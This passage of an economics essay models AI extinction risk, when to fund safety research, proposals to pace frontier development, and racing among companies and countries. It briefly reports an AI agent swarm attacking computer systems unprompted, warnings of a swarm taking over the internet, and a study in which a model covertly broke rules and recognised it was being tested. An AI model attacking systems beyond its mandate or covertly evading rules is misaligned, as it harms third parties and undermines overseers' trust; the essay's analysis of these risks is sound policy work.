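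Jones's value of life has better support because it comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. It could be too low for extinction, which would also end every family and culture, but an argument for a higher value should rest on those losses, not on a minimum income of about a dollar a year. Even the 16 percent limit does not mean the planner should launch at that risk, because the analysis leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system.

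Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but delayed. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept it if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces a loss that far away to 0.28 percent of its size, so the planner regards it as no worse than a 0.28 percent risk of extinction today. Anyone who finds this result shocking has a reason to use a lower rate of pure time preference for extinction.

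### When standing still is also dangerous

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that some dangerous technology already exists. A society that stopped all progress today would have to live indefinitely with its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer viruses.

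In an earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explain the argument in terms of state risk, the danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year until it develops good enough defences. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 25 years and the total risk is about 5 percent. If progress stops, the total risk reaches 18 percent after a century and 86 percent after a thousand years.

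Faster progress can lower the total risk of extinction even if it temporarily raises the yearly risk, because humanity spends less time in each dangerous stage. This requires that a safe stage exists. If no level of technology is safe enough, extinction is certain at any speed, and faster growth may only make it happen sooner.

Growth can also make society safer. In the draft's model, better technology raises both potential consumption and the danger, but society can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption. Suppose the danger is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of potential output that people consume. If technology doubles and people consume the same amount as before, that share halves, and so does the danger. Richer people have more reason to give up consumption for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.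 If η is high enough, the yearly risk first rises with growth and then falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. A society growing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up. Above that rate, the trade-off Jones describes applies.

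AI developers may still have reason to wait. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of extinction during the delay. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of survival with a delay of about 8 years when the background risk is 1 percent a year, and about 29 years when it is 0.1 percent. Waiting forever would be best only if the background risk were zero.

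The case for growth can fail for several reasons, one of which is unbalanced progress. In one example from the draft, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while faster growth makes dangerous technology arrive sooner, which reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI could fit this pattern if the ability to design viruses improved faster than vaccines and screening. Speeding up the defences alone would be safer than speeding up everything.

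Governments may also fail to spend their new wealth on safety. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, commenters pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. AI companies racing one another face the same problem.

Finally, some of the danger is transition risk, the risk of moving to a new level of technology. If each new generation of AI carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, reaching it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the most dangerous generation lowers it. If shorter gaps between generations also leave less time for testing, faster development raises the risk. A government worried mainly about losing control of new AI systems could then have good reason to slow AI development, even if it wanted the rest of the economy to grow as fast as possible.

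## Whether to spend on safety now or later

A donor or government with money for AI safety can spend it now, or invest it, earn a return, and spend more later. Better research tools may also let each dollar achieve more later. But money saved to prevent an irreversible catastrophe cannot serve that purpose if the catastrophe happens first.

### A test for waiting a year

At some point, extra safety spending will stop making a difference, either because AI has already caused a catastrophe or because people have made it reliably safe. If p is the chance that this decisive moment passes within a year, waiting a year multiplies the expected impact of a dollar by

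(1 + i)(1 − p)(1 + q)

where i is the return on invested funds and q is the yearly growth in what a dollar of research achieves. The discount rate does not appear, because a dollar spent this year and a dollar spent next year protect the same later future.

Suppose funds earn 5 percent a year and p is 10 percent. If research productivity grows by 20 percent a year, waiting a year multiplies impact by 1.05 × 0.9 × 1.2, or about 1.13, so the funder should wait. If productivity grows by 5 percent, the multiplier is about 0.99, and spending now is slightly better. The two options are equally good when productivity grows by about 5.8 percent.

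| Chance that the moment passes within a year | Productivity grows 5% | Productivity grows 20% | Productivity grows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that it becomes too late to act, and that productivity grows 20 percent a year. A funder who waited five years would have 1.9 times the expected impact of spending now, but also a 41 percent chance of having waited too long to achieve anything.

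### What the test leaves out

Some research takes years however much money it gets. This makes no difference if p is constant, because each year of delay still cuts a four-year project's chance of finishing in time by a tenth. It matters a great deal if the decisive moment has a rough date. If that moment is five years away, a four-year project has to start within a year. One that starts in year two won't finish in time, however much productivity grows, unless better tools also shorten the work.

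Findings about today's AI systems can also lose value as the systems change. If the findings lose a tenth of their value each year, waiting avoids one year of that loss and raises the 0.99 in the example to 1.10.

Early work can also make later money more useful. Suppose a funder expects to have $500 million for safety in five years, and that spending $10 million now on training researchers would make that money 5 percent more effective. The training would be worth $25 million of later spending, whereas the same $10 million invested at 5 percent a year would grow to $12.8 million. Even a funder who wants to save most of its budget may therefore have good reason to pay for training and basic tools now.

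Finally, the test applies to one extra dollar, but returns diminish when a funder spends a whole budget at once. In his research on patient philanthropy, Philip Trammell argues that donors who care about the future more than most people do should often invest their money and give it away slowly. Interest rates reflect other people's impatience, so patient donors earn more than they need as compensation for waiting.

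In a simple model of this kind, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. The donor should then spend roughly ρ + p of the fund each year, regardless of the fund's returns or the growth of productivity. If pure time preference (ρ) is 0.5 percent, the donor should spend 0.5 percent of the fund a year when no decisive moment is in sight, and about 10.5 percent when p is 10 percent. The rule fits aid that brings benefits every year better than it fits research for a single critical moment. But it shows that the case for patience weakens quickly when the money may soon become useless.

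### Proposals to buy time

So far p has been fixed, but slower AI development would lower it. Cutting p from 10 to 5 percent raises the figure in the example from 0.99 to 1.05. Slower development also gives researchers more time to use the money they already have.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now considers current models extremely informative, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, he also warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet.

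Higher research productivity alone would not justify spending now, since next year's models may be more informative still. Amodei's argument for acting now also depends on p rising. In the test, if productivity grows by 20 percent a year, spending now is better than waiting if p exceeds about 21 percent.

Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*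 (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, a response published by AI Futures Project that August, sets out four options. Three of them restrict how companies use compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.

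| Option | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements | All compute serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies may keep their most relevant methods out of research they must publish |
| Use only older models for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise when a model is doing AI research |
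| Cap the risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must be accurate and resist pressure from companies |

Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators cannot easily tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would have to share the results with its competitors.

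The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk the best option if governments can run it competently. Fixed shares of compute cause most of their delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas a cap slows companies most when the danger is greatest. The example cap is still very loose, because three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months.

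The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing today, but all favour moderate trials now, such as testing a rule that reserves 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety.

### Gan's model of safety knowledge

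Extra time reduces risk only if researchers turn it into protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. As in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an AI company splits its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, which adds to a lasting stock of knowledge, S. The monthly hazard rate is

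h = (a + b × speed) × e^(−S)

Here a is the monthly state risk of having the current model in the world, and b is the transition risk of each unit of added capability. Every 0.69 added to S halves both. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. A month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using 20 times as much compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish and some learning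 needs no dedicated compute.

Gan's regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 4.9 percent a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It has to commit to a rule before knowing how productive safety research is, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes as evidence arrives.

Without safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. If the company devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as it is in this scenario, the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

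Gan then describes a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then follow the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety.

This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13 percent of the five-year total. The five-year loss looks small because services improve so fast that the first two years account for only about 7 percent of that total.

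Gan does not adjust these losses for the chance that nobody is left to use the services. If a catastrophe ended all services, customers could expect about 80 percent of the full five-year value under the policy, but less than a third at full speed. The 13 percent figure is therefore a poor summary of what customers lose under the policy for anyone who accepts the scenario's risks, but someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 1 percent would see the 13 percent as a real loss.

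The promises also protect people less than they may seem to, because a hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policy has a much lower chance of catastrophe because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### Early or late research

Gan's model also shows when a pause for safety research does the most good. If the company later resumes the same path, a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

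L × A − w

where L is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state risk of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The gain shrinks as development proceeds, since less danger lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk.

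This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, and with Bostrom's advice to save most of a pause until the finished system is available for study. Their reasoning is that stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research compute to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk with the best timing |
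|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

A long wait is best only when research becomes much more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by just three percentage points. Tripled productivity is not enough by itself because most of the improvement comes in the last few months, when much of the danger that earlier research could have reduced has already passed. These results assume that the danger ends with the 18-month development path. If it continued, late research would be worth more.

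A delay can raise the chance of catastrophe if it brings no useful research. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute would raise that chance by about 5 percentage points, and a rule requiring AI research to use older models would raise it by about 17 points. The chance would rise because both policies would keep the world exposed to dangerous models for longer.

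### How productive is safety research?

The figures of 75 percent and 18 months are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example", while describing itself as highly uncertain. In the same example, risk assessments and government caps lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treated those caps as equivalent to a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be, so the 8.3 percent monthly improvement is inferred from a guess about the effects of policy.

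The problem remains when the starting risk is lower. Gan reran the scenario with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowered the ceiling in proportion, and found that safety research had to be just as productive relative to the assumed value. Gan's results therefore depend on the same unmeasured effect as Jones's estimates of justified spending.

Researchers have measured some narrower effects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that block requests for dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, and raised the compute needed to run the model by about 24 percent. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not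 to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained model was more likely to identify that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

These are large improvements for modest costs, and they are evidence that safety research achieves something. But a twentyfold fall in successful attacks on one model does not mean a twentyfold fall in the risk of catastrophe, because attackers can find new methods or use another company's model.

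Economists often assume a relationship between safety effort and accidents instead of measuring one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety training data. If that power were one half, doubling the data would cut those costs by 29 percent. Tsoy applies this to ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. He finds that a company supplying AI models to other businesses may invest too little in safety, because its customers receive part of the benefit without fully paying for it.

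Better measurements would be valuable even if they did not make research more productive. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can only rule out productivity below 69 percent of the assumed value must ask customers to give up 13 percent of five-year services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, customers would have to give up only 4.1 percent for the regulator to keep the same two promises. This is a reason to spend some money early on finding out what works, even for a funder who expects to spend most of their money later.

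### Competing companies

Gan's policy for a single company assumes that the company obeys, and represents its rivals only by a limit on delay. But a company that slows down may lose its market to a rival that doesn't. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, and would give up its chance of winning.

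A second model shows how large this effect could be. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his scenario to several companies competing for a commercial prize. A company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + k × (N − 1) × s

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, k at 0.075 and s at one half, a month's delay is worthwhile for a company acting alone only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that binds all three, a month's delay is worthwhile for the industry if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 points. The threshold is higher for a company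 acting alone because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and loses part of its chance of winning to the others.

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three companies, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
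| Common rule for three companies, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Every company in the table spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, so a year's delay leaves a 47 percent risk. The risk is 8 percent or less when a company devotes the extra year, and most of its later compute, to safety research.

Restraint by one company reduces risk far less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three racing companies stopped creating any danger and the others carried on unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 60 percent. That company would probably lose more from restraint than it gained in safety, although the public might still consider the restraint worthwhile.

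The two models predict different responses from rivals. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way after a large cut, and under some assumptions they speed up after a small one. A public pledge is therefore worth more if outsiders can verify it, which is a point in favour of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

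Mandatory safety work can also lose some of its effect. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could make AI safer but would not slow the race.

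Gan chose the value of k so that three competing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, so the 75 percent row is not evidence that companies race this hard. But the direction of the result gives companies a self-interested reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone lets each of them be more careful without falling behind. Amodei's call for common limits is therefore consistent with both commercial interest and concern about safety.

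### Competing countries

Governments face the same problem, but no higher authority can impose a common rule on them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the cost of a catastrophe does not affect either side's decision, because both sides suffer it whoever causes it, so each acts only on the fear of coming second. This holds only if a country's restraint does not change the chance of catastrophe. If one country causes half the danger, slowing down protects its own citizens too.

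In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in any country's interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leaves safety researchers less time to succeed. They add that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

The United States could probably slow down alone for a while. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state.

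How a country slows down also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) finds that a cap on monthly risk, or a rule requiring AI research to use older models, makes the leading country's own AI safer but raises the risk for the world if its rival keeps racing. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when the rival can catch up using highly capable but less protected systems. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project's preferred option could therefore be worse than its simpler alternative if China does not take part.

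An agreement between the two countries avoids this problem but becomes harder to maintain over time. Chip production continues during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance. In Gan's example, the time the weaker country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. The shorter this warning time, the more monitoring each side needs, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32.
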